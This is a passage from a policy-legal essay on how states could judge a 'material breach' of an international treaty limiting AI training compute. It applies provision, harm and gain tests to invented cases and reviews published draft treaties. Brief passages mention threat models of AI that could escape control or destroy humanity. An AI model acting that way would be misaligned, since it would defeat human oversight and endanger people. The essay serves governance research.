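B must also connect the act to A's government. If a company carried out the forbidden run, B has to show that A allowed it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that promptly reported a company would probably not be its accomplice, but silence from a government that could be expected to know would look like complicity.

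The evidence will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues recommend that B first request an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then ask for more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, B could demand that A switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. They also mention partial penalties for ambiguous violations, but if B imposed a penalty that the agreement did not provide for and A turned out to have complied, B would itself be in breach.

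To apply the harm test, B needs everything the provision test requires except proof that the provision is essential, and must also connect the violation to a danger. It must find out what the forbidden model can do, how A is likely to use it, and how much safer B would have been without it. Evaluations help only with the first of these, and their results may be misleading. B's task is easier if it defines the harm as lost assurance, because it can then rely on facts it would collect for the provision test.

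The gain test requires information that perhaps only A has. B can estimate what a forbidden run cost, because chip-hours have a market price. At $2 an hour, the figure Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the 278 million chip-hours in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $560 million. This is only a lower bound on A's gain, because the model's value to A depends on A's plans and on what its engineers learned. What A saved by skipping an evaluation is easier to estimate.

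The technology that would make verification acceptable to A also makes the harm and gain tests harder to apply. Governments are unlikely to let a rival examine their best models, so Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart look for methods that reveal as little as possible. In the strictest version, the inspectors' computer reports only whether A has complied. That answer may be enough for the provision test, but B could not learn from it how dangerous the model is or what A gained from the model. To find out, B would need much deeper access to A's models and records, and it would have to ask for that access after accusing A of a violation.

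## The tests applied to five breaches of an AI agreement

If inspectors may report only whether A has complied, B must judge A's conduct without knowing how dangerous the result is or how much A gained. In each of the five cases below, A breaks a duty under the invented agreement, and B can prove the breach but no damage. Some of the verdicts are debatable. Ceylon told a UN General Assembly committee in 1967 that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material, according to comments collected by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states.

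The table uses the literal reading of the provision test, under which any violation of an essential provision is material. Under the harm test, B must show damage or a definite increase in danger. Under the gain test, B must show that A obtained a substantial advantage or avoided a substantial cost.

| Breach | Provision test | Harm test | Gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declares a cluster three months late | Material, if the deadline is part of the duty to declare | Not material: B lacked information but suffered no damage | Not material: A gained three months of privacy |
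| A training run goes 20 per cent over the threshold and yields an unremarkable model | Material: the threshold is the central limit | Not material: B can show no added danger | Probably not material: A gained a few months |
| B finds a large undeclared cluster but no proof of training | Material: B cannot check the threshold if A hides chips | Not material, unless lost assurance counts as harm | Not proven: A had the means to train a forbidden model, but B cannot show that it did |
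| A skips a required evaluation on a model that later proves harmless | Material, if the preamble defines the purpose | Not material: the model hurt nobody | Not material, unless the test was very expensive |
| A refuses entry to inspectors | Material: the other limits depend on inspection | Not proven: any evidence is inside | Not proven: any evidence is inside |

### Late and hidden clusters

The late declaration and the hidden cluster violate the same duty. In this example, the late cluster has 20,000 chips. The hidden one has 100,000, and B finds it after a year.

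Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, counts punctual reporting as part of complying with a treaty, so A's lateness is a breach. On the literal reading, it may well be material. On the stricter reading, which requires the violation itself to be significant, B must also show that the three-month delay mattered.

B could do this by calculating what A might have done with the chips in the meantime. In 90 days, 20,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold. A cluster would need almost 129,000 chips to complete a forbidden run in that time. The same delay is therefore close to a clerical fault for a small cluster but serious for a very large one. This calculation leaves out the possibility that A linked the 20,000 chips to others elsewhere.

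Until A declares the late cluster, B cannot tell whether A is slow or hiding something. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether nuclear declarations are correct and complete. A's list of clusters was incomplete in both cases, but in one A completed it voluntarily. B has good reason to reward that, because if any late declaration let B end the agreement, an official who had missed the deadline might prefer to say nothing.

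The hidden cluster is a much more serious breach. Its chips could have completed three forbidden runs in a year. B cannot prove that A trained anything on them, so the harm test gives a sensible answer here only if lost assurance counts as harm.

A government could hardly build such a cluster by mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip into a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. A cluster that B finds years later would then consist of chips that A left out of its first declaration or later hid from the inspectors. The hiding place may also be evidence of intent, since a government that put a data centre on the seabed could not plausibly call the omission a clerical error. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide "dark compute" there,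 although it was unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train frontier models.

On the stricter reading, the hidden cluster is a material breach and the late declaration of 20,000 chips is not. On the literal reading, lawyers can distinguish the two breaches only if they treat the deadline as a separate provision.

### An overrun with little to show for it

A's oversized run used 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fifth over the limit. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the excess took about 23 days, and at $2 per chip-hour it cost about $111 million. The excess is larger than the 10 per cent measurement error assumed earlier, so B can prove it. The breach is material on the literal reading and probably on the stricter one, since three weeks of additional training is a substantial amount.

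A will reply, with some support, that the limit exists to prevent dangerous models and that this model is ordinary. Scher and Thiergart suggest that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps by requiring approval of a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), but they consider AI safety science too underdeveloped to discuss this properly. Baker and colleagues add that proving a run stayed under a limit does not show that the limit addresses the danger.

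These are good reasons to choose the limit carefully, but weaker reasons to excuse A after it has crossed the limit. The two states agreed on a number because they could not measure danger directly. If A can reargue how dangerous a model is whenever one performs worse than expected, B loses the benefit of having a number.

A's gain was modest. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, A could have trained the same model within the limit about three months later. The head start would be about six months at the slower rate of progress assumed earlier, and about six weeks at the faster rate. B would also have to count whatever A's engineers learned from the run, which B cannot observe.

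The harm and gain tests also make the verdict depend on luck. When A's engineers continued past the threshold, they did not know exactly what the model would be able to do. Another developer could exceed the limit by the same amount and produce a model that can break into power grids. Under these tests, only the second overrun is a material breach, though both developers took the same risk. B could avoid this by judging each run by its expected danger when it crossed the threshold, but then the verdict would depend on probabilities that experts cannot agree on.

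### The skipped evaluation

B can prove this breach fairly easily once it knows that the model exists, because A must produce a genuine evaluation and has none. Baker and colleagues explain that when a rule requires a state to do something, inspectors need only check that the work it reports is genuine, whereas for a prohibition they would have to rule out secret computing elsewhere.

It is less clear that the duty is essential. The preamble's aim supports B's argument that it is. A can answer that a test proving so little cannot be essential to anything, but the parties knew the limits of testing when they agreed to it.

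The model's good behaviour helps A less than it might seem. In the earlier example, one in five models of a certain kind was dangerous. If A skips the evaluations on five unrelated models of that kind, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous. Under a test of actual harm, each omission is immaterial until a dangerous model causes harm, and by then it is too late for an evaluation to serve as a warning.

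Even so, a single skipped evaluation on one declared model is probably the weakest of the five grounds for ending the agreement, apart from the late declaration. A can still run the evaluation, and B can see whether it does. Under the gain test, B can estimate what A saved by skipping the evaluation, and perhaps what A earned by releasing the model a few weeks early. In most cases these gains will be small compared with the value of the agreement.

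### Inspectors at the gate

If A refuses to admit inspectors, B cannot find out whether A has violated anything else. In the debate recorded by the United Nations (1963), even Briggs accepted a refusal to arbitrate as a material breach. Refusing inspection closely resembles refusing arbitration, because both block the means of settling whether a state has kept its promises.

Dunworth finds it hard to imagine states today accepting obligations on weapons of mass destruction without some way to see what the other parties are doing. If the same is true of AI, B would probably not have signed without the right to inspect, and the threshold could hardly work without that right.

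The harm and gain tests work worst here. If the building contains a forbidden model, A has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, and its refusal keeps B from proving harm or gain. Under a pure harm test, a cheating state therefore does best to refuse every inspection that might incriminate it. Presuming harm from a refusal would remove that advantage, but B would then be relying on the refusal itself, as it does under the provision test.

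An honest government may also refuse an inspection. The building might hold weapons designs unrelated to AI, or B might be using inspections to collect commercial secrets. If A offers another way to check, such as inspectors from a neutral state or measurements of the building's power use, the refusal is less serious than a flat rejection. On the stricter reading, B would have to consider that offer before calling the breach material.

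### What happens when the facts change

Under the harm test, no case in the table is clearly a material breach, largely because B cannot prove damage in any of them. If the oversized model had shut down hospitals and B could trace the attack to it, the violation would be material under both the harm test and the provision test, and grave on any reading.

The provision test can also miss serious breaches. Suppose a clause in the agreement requires the parties to send their reports through an encrypted channel. A's official sends one by ordinary email, and thieves intercept its description of how to make a model attack power grids. The harm could be enormous, but a lawyer could easily conclude that the clause is not essential because it looks like an administrative detail.

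### Counting wrong findings

B's analysts will make mistakes whichever test B adopts. The following comparison uses invented figures for 1,000 state-years, 50 of which contain a serious violation. A state-year is one state observed for one year.

With a rule based on observable acts, such as refusing inspectors or hiding chips, B detects 40 of the 50 serious violations (80 per cent). It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 state-years (10 per cent), either because it misread the evidence or because the breach was real but trivial. With a rule that requires proof of harm, B detects 15 of the serious violations (30 per cent) and wrongly flags about 48 of the other state-years (5 per cent).

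Only about 30 per cent of the findings are right under the first rule and 24 per cent under the second. Serious violations are rare in the example, so even a low error rate across the 950 state-years without one produces more findings than a high success rate across the 50 violations. If B ended the agreement after every finding, at least seven in ten terminations would be mistakes under either rule. If errors in different years are unrelated, a state that never committed a serious violation would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one wrong finding over ten years under the rule based on acts, and a 40 per cent chance under the other.

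These results depend heavily on how common serious violations are. With 200 serious violations instead of 50, the share of correct findings rises to 67 per cent for the rule based on acts and 60 per cent for proof of harm. With only 10, the shares fall to about 7 and 6 per cent.

The rule based on acts stays ahead in each case because under it B is eight times as likely to flag a serious violation as an innocent state-year, compared with six times when B has to prove harm. Findings of harm would be more reliable if B wrongly found harm in fewer than 3.75 per cent of innocent state-years. Supporters of the harm test could fairly argue that the 5 per cent used here is too high, because no state would invent damage such as a wrecked hospital. But B could still blame the wrong state for real damage, and with AI that mistake is more likely than inventing the damage.

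B must also decide which errors matter more. The rule based on acts detects 25 additional serious violations but produces about 48 additional wrong findings, so it is the better choice if missing a serious violation harms B more than about 1.9 times as much as a wrong finding does. B can easily accept the extra wrong findings if they lead only to awkward meetings, but the harm may be far too great if a wrong finding ends the agreement.

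### For and against each test

Jurists disagreed about much the same errors long before AI. The 1966 commentary in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* describes some as more concerned with the innocent party's need for a sanction, since no effective machinery existed to enforce treaties. Others worried more that a state would use "a trivial or even fictitious breach" as a pretext.

The provision test serves the first concern well. B can apply it before any damage occurs, which matters a great deal if the damage would be irreversible. It also protects the rules on inspections and declarations, which a state can violate without directly hurting anyone. B can usually explain its case to other governments by pointing to an act, without first convincing them that a model is dangerous.

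The second concern is a serious objection to the provision test. A government that has pulled ahead in AI and no longer wants the limit could look for a form that another party filed late and call it a material breach. The literal reading would also be hardest on states with small bureaucracies. Dunworth points out that the vast majority of states have never had stockpiles of the weapons that these treaties cover, and that national implementation has become complex, slow and expensive. In an AI agreement with many parties, a country with three officials working on the subject might miss more deadlines than a country that is hiding something.

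The harm test would usually protect that country, and it would keep the agreement in force despite harmless lapses. This is an advantage because governments might find it very hard to negotiate a second AI treaty after the first collapsed. The test also directs attention to what the parties fear. But it would protect poorly against pretexts unless B had to prove harm that had already occurred. If B may rely on expected harm, a government looking for an excuse can exaggerate the danger of a model at least as easily as the importance of a clause.

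The gain test at least measures whether the violator benefited from cheating, which a government needs to know if it wants to deter the next violation. Its main weakness is that A holds most of the evidence. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993), a paper on how much wrongdoers should pay under domestic law, identifies another problem. If a court orders someone who gained $1,000 to pay $950 because it slightly underestimated the gain, the wrongdoer still profits by $50, however large the harm. If the harm was $20,000 and liability is based on harm, the court can underestimate the harm by a lot and still deter the act.

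In a numerical example, a million people each decide whether to commit an act, with gains and harms spread evenly between $1 and $100. Those whose acts appear to do more harm than good must pay either the estimated gain or the estimated harm, and they know in advance what errors the court will make. When both estimates can be wrong by up to $1, total welfare falls 32 per cent below its best possible level if liability is based on gain, but less than 1 per cent if it is based on harm. Even when the estimate of harm can be wrong by up to $25, the loss under harm-based liability is only 4 per cent.

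This favours harm over gain when a court sets the size of a penalty. It is less relevant to whether a state may end a treaty, and the result depends on errors in estimating harm being small compared with those that could arise in AI, where two experts' estimates of expected harm might differ a thousandfold. A simple partial remedy is for B to make A lose the estimated gain plus a margin larger than the likely error, so that a small underestimate of the gain no longer leaves A with a profit.

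### Starting with the provision and then measuring the breach

B could combine the tests in several ways. It might require both a forbidden act and proof of harm before ending the agreement. Or it might open a case when an essential provision is violated, investigate, and base its response on the size of the violation. The table compares these rules for the same 1,000 state-years, assuming that errors about acts and errors about harm are unrelated, and that an investigation confirms 90 per cent of the serious violations it examines and clears 90 per cent of the wrong findings.

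| Rule | Serious violations found, out of 50 | Wrong findings, out of 950 | Share of findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable act | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Proof of harm | 15 | 48 | 24% |
| Both required | 12 | 5 | 72% |
| Observable act, then investigation | 36 | 10 | 79% |

Requiring both makes B's findings much more reliable, but it misses 38 of the 50 serious violations. The investigation achieves similar reliability and misses only 14. Much of this result depends on the generous assumption about how well B investigates. If the investigation cleared only half of the wrong findings, 43 per cent of the remaining findings would be right, which is still too few to justify automatic termination. The result would also be worse if B's investigators relied on the same faulty intelligence that started the case.

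B can judge the size of a violation without predicting a catastrophe. For clusters, it can count the undeclared chip-hours. The late cluster had about 43 million before A declared it, and the hidden one had about 876 million, roughly twenty times as many. A forbidden run needs 278 million. For the overrun, B can use the excess FLOP and the months of progress it represents. If inspectors cannot enter a building, B can estimate the largest violation that A might be hiding there from the building's power supply, which limits how many chips it can run.

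B can then choose from a range of responses. Dunworth describes enforcement as a continuum that starts with technical or legal help and extends to public criticism, the suspension of privileges and sanctions. She also reports two competing explanations of why states comply. The first is that they comply only when it is directly in their interest, so sanctions are essential. The second emphasises longer-term interests, such as reputation and commitment to the system, and favours encouragement. An investigation can show which response suits the case. A short-staffed ministry that declared 20,000 chips late needs help with its paperwork, while a government that hid 100,000 chips should lose some of the agreement's benefits and either put the chips under monitoring or dismantle them.

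B could respond to the skipped evaluation by demanding the test within a few weeks and suspending part of the agreement if A did not run it. A refusal of entry calls for a shorter deadline, because A may be moving equipment while the two sides argue. The overrun deserves a stronger response than the skipped test because A cannot undo the training, but a first excess of 20 per cent would hardly justify giving up all of A's restraint.

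This approach largely postpones the dispute over how grave the breach is, but B will know more by then, and the two sides will be arguing about how long to suspend the agreement instead of whether it still exists. A might also break the rules in small steps, keeping each violation below the level that brings a strong response. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this, and add that the enforcing parties could instead impose a penalty with some probability. B could also add up the hidden chip-hours from all of A's violations over several years.

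Delay is a more serious problem. A six-month investigation would be useless if it left a cluster of 100,000 chips running, because A could finish a forbidden run in that time. Pausing the cluster during the investigation could cost A a great deal of money if A is innocent, but a pause would be easier to reverse than ending the agreement.

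## How AI agreements could define a material breach

A and B could have settled many of these questions in advance, because paragraph 4 of Article 60 preserves a treaty's own rules for a breach. Since 2023, researchers have published several drafts and outlines of treaties to limit AI. Most give exact figures for how much training to allow but leave material breach undefined.

### What the published drafts provide

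*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed text. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the limit A and B chose, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP before it started. Under Article V, states would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities and update their registers every 90 days.

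Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples would need less than three hours, so a state that had to wait out the Vienna Convention's three-month notice period could not act in time to stop it.

Under Article XI, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation. The other state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. If that fails, the complaining state can go to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it may order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The same responses are available for any violation, whether a register submitted late or a secret superintelligence project. Because the Council acts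 by consensus, the United States and China could apparently each block a finding against itself.

Protective Actions under Article XII include cyber sabotage and military strikes. A state may take them on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the Council reviews each one. But under Article II, the parties must assume that any unauthorised development over the limits aims at superintelligence. This would cover even an unauthorised run that went one per cent over the limit, which would take 100 seconds on the cluster of 100,000 chips. The draft gives the accused state no explicit way to rebut the assumption.

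Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has the same training limits but a 15-member council that decides by majority, so no government could veto a finding against itself. The draft has no breach clause, perhaps partly because its drafters are, in their own words, "not well-versed in international law". A note to Article XV mentions that the United States left the INF Treaty over Russian non-compliance, but the draft has no rule for such a case.

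Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. States would regulate systems above a lower threshold of 10²¹. Some of the wording would cause trouble in a dispute over breach:

- Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers commonly train models with less precise numbers. Read literally, a 16-bit run of any size would never reach the ceiling. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.
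- States must prohibit the possession and use of systems above the ceiling, as well as their development. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, there were already between 50 and 100 such models, and developers had released many of them openly. A state whose citizens kept using them could face an accusation of breach on the treaty's first day.
- States promise only to negotiate a procedure for outside investigators. Until they agree on one, a state could turn investigators away without violating any duty to admit them.

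Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a "conditional" treaty under which AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit the models above it. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the model's development. Ignoring such a judgment would presumably be the most serious violation. A government could avoid an unfavorable judgment by pressuring its own institute, so the institutes' independence might be as essential as the duty to pause.

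*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how a limit should end. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limit. The parties could then extend the agreement by two years. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention's rules on withdrawal and changed circumstances, but the final recommendations include no rule on breach.

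| Draft | Training limit | Who rules on a violation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | United States and China, by consensus | 12 months' notice, giving up large clusters |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10²⁴ FLOP | Council of 15, by majority | 12 months' notice, giving up large clusters |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | No set body; the parties negotiate | 6 months' notice |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes set a threshold for audits | No set body; states enforce the treaty | No recommendation |
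| Finke | A compute limit, with no figure | No recommendation | 4 months' notice |

Governments had not gone further by mid-2026, when Finke described efforts towards an agreement as still in very early stages. Scholefield and colleagues list intergovernmental initiatives up to early 2025, including OECD principles and a G7 code of conduct. Many of these initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on training. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that need closer regulation, not to ban them.

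If one of these drafts became a treaty as written, a state that wanted to end or suspend it over a violation would have to rely on Article 60, or on the same rules in customary international law. Under the two drafts that require 12 months' notice to withdraw, this would give a government that wanted to leave a strong reason to accuse another of a material breach. A state that withdraws under either draft must also surrender or disable its large clusters. But if it could show that another party had committed a material breach, it might suspend the treaty for itself under paragraph 2(c) after three months and keep its chips. The other parties could answer that the treaty's own procedures replace Article 60, but neither draft makes this explicit.

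### Naming the essential provisions

The specimen clauses that follow are for the agreement between A and B, and most of their figures are invented. A and B could start by naming the provisions that matter most:

> *The duties to respect the training limit, declare clusters and admit inspectors are essential. Violating one of them is a material breach if the violation is significant. Violating any other duty is a material breach only if it puts another Party in grave danger.*

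Defining material breach in an AI agreement would spare the parties an argument about the treaty's purpose, which each could otherwise describe broadly or narrowly to suit its case. The definition would also settle whether the violation itself must be serious, which Article 60 leaves open.

The duty to evaluate models is harder to classify. A and B could leave it off the list of essential provisions but agree that refusing to run an overdue evaluation after a written demand violates an essential provision. A single missed test would then lead to a demand, while a government that kept refusing to test its models could not dismiss the matter as secondary.

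A violator could use such a list to find the duties it can break with little consequence, and negotiators may leave out something that later proves important. The final sentence of the clause covers the worst of these cases. In the earlier example of the intercepted email, B could claim a material breach even though the rule on encrypted channels is not on the list. B would have to prove the danger, but this burden would apply only in cases the parties had not foreseen.

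A and B should also decide whether preparation counts as a breach. The Danube judgment suggests that assembling a cluster for a forbidden run would not breach their training limit. Scher and colleagues would forbid states to "seek to develop" superintelligence, which would cover some preparations. But a large cluster has many lawful uses, so A and B would need to specify what other evidence would show an intention to exceed the limit, such as an approved plan for the run.

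### False declarations and refused inspections

When A refuses to open a building, the agreement could make A bear the consequences of the uncertainty:

> *The panel shall presume a material breach if a Party knowingly makes a false declaration about a cluster or fails to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a valid request. The Party may rebut the presumption within ten days by providing equivalent access or evidence.*

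In resolution 1441, the Security Council included false statements in its definition of a further material breach, and the WTO presumes that an infringement causes harm. The presumption here would be narrower than the one in Article II of Scher and colleagues' draft. It would concern how serious the violation is, not whether A was trying to build superintelligence, and A could rebut it.

If A had an honest reason to refuse, it could offer power measurements or neutral inspectors, and the panel would decide whether these were enough to resolve B's question. Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each state, which would reduce the risk of harassment. They also let the inspected state approve the inspectors. A and B should agree on a list of inspectors in advance. Otherwise, A could keep a site closed by rejecting every inspector B proposed.

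The panel could infer from the circumstances, such as the number of chips A left out, that A acted "knowingly", even though B can rarely prove what A's officials knew.

### Numerical bands for excess training

A and B could define "significant" in numbers for the training limit. The table shows how long each excess would take on 100,000 chips and how large a head start it would give A. The head starts are based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite.

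| Excess over 10²⁷ FLOP | Extra time | Head start | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Up to 12 days | Up to 1 month | Not material; A's limit falls by twice the excess for a year |
| 10–50% | 12–58 days | 1 to 4½ months | Partial suspension; material if A concealed it |
| Over 50% | Over 58 days | Over 4½ months | Material |

Governments will be tempted to treat the first band as an allowance and plan every run for 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower limit in the following year is meant to prevent this. If A goes 10 per cent over, its next runs may not exceed 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a cut larger than the excess. A state that needs only one large run might accept that cut, so the panel should treat a planned excess as more serious than a mistake.

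The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar tolerance when they limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons in 1974. Neither could predict the size of an explosion exactly, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could request consultations about them. Engineers can count a computer's operations much more precisely than they can predict the size of an explosion, which is an argument for a narrower first band when inspectors have access to A's own records.

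If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a run on 100,000 chips would pass through the first band in only about 17 minutes, too little time for B to notice and object. Inspectors would have to check the size of each run before it started.

A run that was lawful when it began could also become a violation before it ended, because the limit may change. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of the technical body change them immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be a security risk. A and B could let the developer pause a run affected by a change, without penalty, while they decided whether it could continue.

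### Adding up small violations

> *The panel shall assess a Party's violations over any 24 months together. Undeclared clusters are a material breach if in total they provided more than 70 million chip-hours.*

That figure is about a quarter of the chip-hours in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The cluster of 20,000 chips that A declared three months late accounted for about 43 million chip-hours, so one such lapse would not be material, but two within 24 months would be. A could not avoid the rule by spreading chips among several sites, provided each site was large enough that A had to declare it.

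Countries often report late even when they aren't hiding anything. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025. Finke reports that only 57 of the 194 parties had done so by September. If an AI agreement had a similar record, a rule that counted missed deadlines as material breaches would put most of its parties in breach.

Counting chip-hours avoids most of this problem. A country with no large clusters can file late every year and its total will still be zero. A country that declares a cluster of just over 10,000 chips one month late adds a little over 7 million chip-hours to its total, and could do so nine times in two years before reaching the limit. Refused inspections have no common unit to add up, so the panel would have to judge them by their frequency and the reasons A gave.

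### Ambiguous evidence and time to explain

The agreement could include Baker and colleagues' steps for responding to ambiguous evidence, which range from a request for an explanation to a temporary shutdown. The first two time limits in the table come from Scher and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| What B knows | What B may demand | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A site uses far more power than A's declarations suggest | An explanation | 5 days |
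| The explanation does not account for the power use | An inspection of the site | Access within 24 hours |
| Inspectors cannot tell what the chips were doing | Interviews, access to records and re-runs of sample work | 30 days |
| The chips could finish a forbidden run in the meantime | A shutdown of the suspect cluster | 30 days, unless the panel extends it |

A could use the time allowed for an explanation to destroy evidence or finish training. In five days, 100,000 chips can perform about 4 per cent of a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which B can probably tolerate. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips could complete 43 forbidden runs in that time. The deadline therefore has to depend on the limit, and B should be able to go straight to a shutdown if a run might finish before A has to answer.

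A shutdown would be expensive if A had done nothing wrong. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $144 million. The agreement could divide the cost:

> *From the first request, the Party under investigation shall preserve all records and models. If the panel finds no violation, the requesting Party shall pay half the cost of any shutdown.*

B would then have to risk $72 million on its suspicion, which should discourage it from using shutdowns to slow a competitor. In a treaty with many parties, a common fund could pay for poorer states, since otherwise only rich ones could ask for a shutdown. If Anyone Builds It favours caution more strongly. Article VII of its draft requires chips to stay off whenever inspectors cannot be confident that nobody is using them for forbidden work. This makes sense if one mistake could kill everyone, but it would cost honest operators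 a great deal while verification remains immature.

After the investigation, A should have a chance to correct the violation. It can declare a hidden cluster or run an overdue evaluation within weeks. It cannot undo a training run, but it could seal the model and stop using it. Scher and colleagues require a state that discovers a forbidden run to report and stop it. A and B could add that a prompt report moves the violation down one band, to give A's officials a reason to admit a mistake.

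### Who decides, and how certain they must be

Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. That is unlikely if the accused state can veto the ruling. A majority vote removes the veto, but governments on a council of 15 may vote with their allies. A and B could instead appoint a small panel:

> *Three experts, chosen by lot from a list that both Parties have approved, shall decide within 30 days whether a violation occurred and whether it was material. They must find it more likely than not before a Party suspends any benefit, and highly probable before a Party terminates this Agreement.*

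The standard of proof can follow from the cost of each kind of mistake. B should act when the expected cost of ignoring a real violation exceeds the expected cost of acting against an innocent state. This happens when the probability of a violation is above:

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of ignoring a real violation)

If a mistaken inspection does a tenth as much harm as a missed violation, B should inspect when the probability of a violation exceeds 9 per cent. If a mistaken suspension does as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold for suspension is 50 per cent. If a mistaken termination does four times as much harm, the threshold for termination is 80 per cent. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of the findings based on an observable act were right, which would justify an inspection but not a suspension. After an investigation, 79 per cent were right,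 which is enough for a partial suspension but just short of the threshold for termination.

The same formula helps explain why Scher and colleagues accept "credible evidence" as enough for drastic measures. If ignoring a violation could do a thousand times as much harm as a mistaken strike, a strike would be justified even if the probability of a violation were only about 0.1 per cent. A government that shared their fear of extinction might accept this reasoning, but one that did not would see the treaty as letting its rivals bomb its data centres on very weak evidence.

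Powerful states may refuse to let three experts rule on their security. The International Law Commission assumed similar resistance in 1966, when it rejected compulsory referral to the World Court. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. But the panel would decide only what A did and which category the violation falls into, and B's government would still choose whether to respond. If the panel missed its deadline, B could suspend some benefits until the panel ruled. The Iran deal had a similar default, which let sanctions return unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

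B may also be unwilling to show the panel its intelligence. It could use that intelligence to request an inspection, for which the standard of proof is low, and then rely on what the inspectors found. But if A had already moved the chips, this would not help, and B would have to choose between protecting a source and proving its case.

### Suspending part of the agreement first

> *After a finding of material breach, the injured Party may suspend the benefits listed in the Annex for up to six months. If the violator still refuses to end the violation or seal the resulting model, the injured Party may suspend the training limit for itself. After a further six months, it may terminate this Agreement.*

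The agreement between A and B has no such annex. It consists of restraints and ways to verify them, so B can suspend very little without training larger models or weakening verification. The parties would need to add something each wants to keep, such as trade in chips or shared research. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others in which an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Removing A's certificate would hurt A without allowing anyone to exceed the training limit.

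A violator could exploit the delay by training a forbidden model and using it for six months while losing only some trade. The panel should therefore be able to shorten both periods if A starts another forbidden run or refuses to seal the model. B could also insist that the cluster be shut down throughout the suspension.

Letting B exceed the limit makes sense if the parties mainly feared falling behind each other, but not if they thought any model above it might escape control. None of the responses that Scher and colleagues list for a violation releases other states from the training limit, but their draft does not clearly exclude Article 60 either. Negotiators who share their view could add one sentence:

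> *No breach by one Party releases another from the training limit.*

A government might well refuse to sign a treaty that held it to the limit while a rival exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would rely on sanctions and, in the end, force to stop the rival. Finke mentions another possibility from earlier research, in which each state would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt their AI development by withholding the key. Such a system would make it much safer to stay bound by the treaty, but Finke assumes it will not be available.

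The rules on breach must also fit the rules on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and a signatory should be able to respond before a state outside the agreement catches up. A and B could discourage accusations made as a way to leave the agreement by requiring the panel to confirm a material breach before either state could leave on that ground, and by keeping both states open to inspection for a year after either left.
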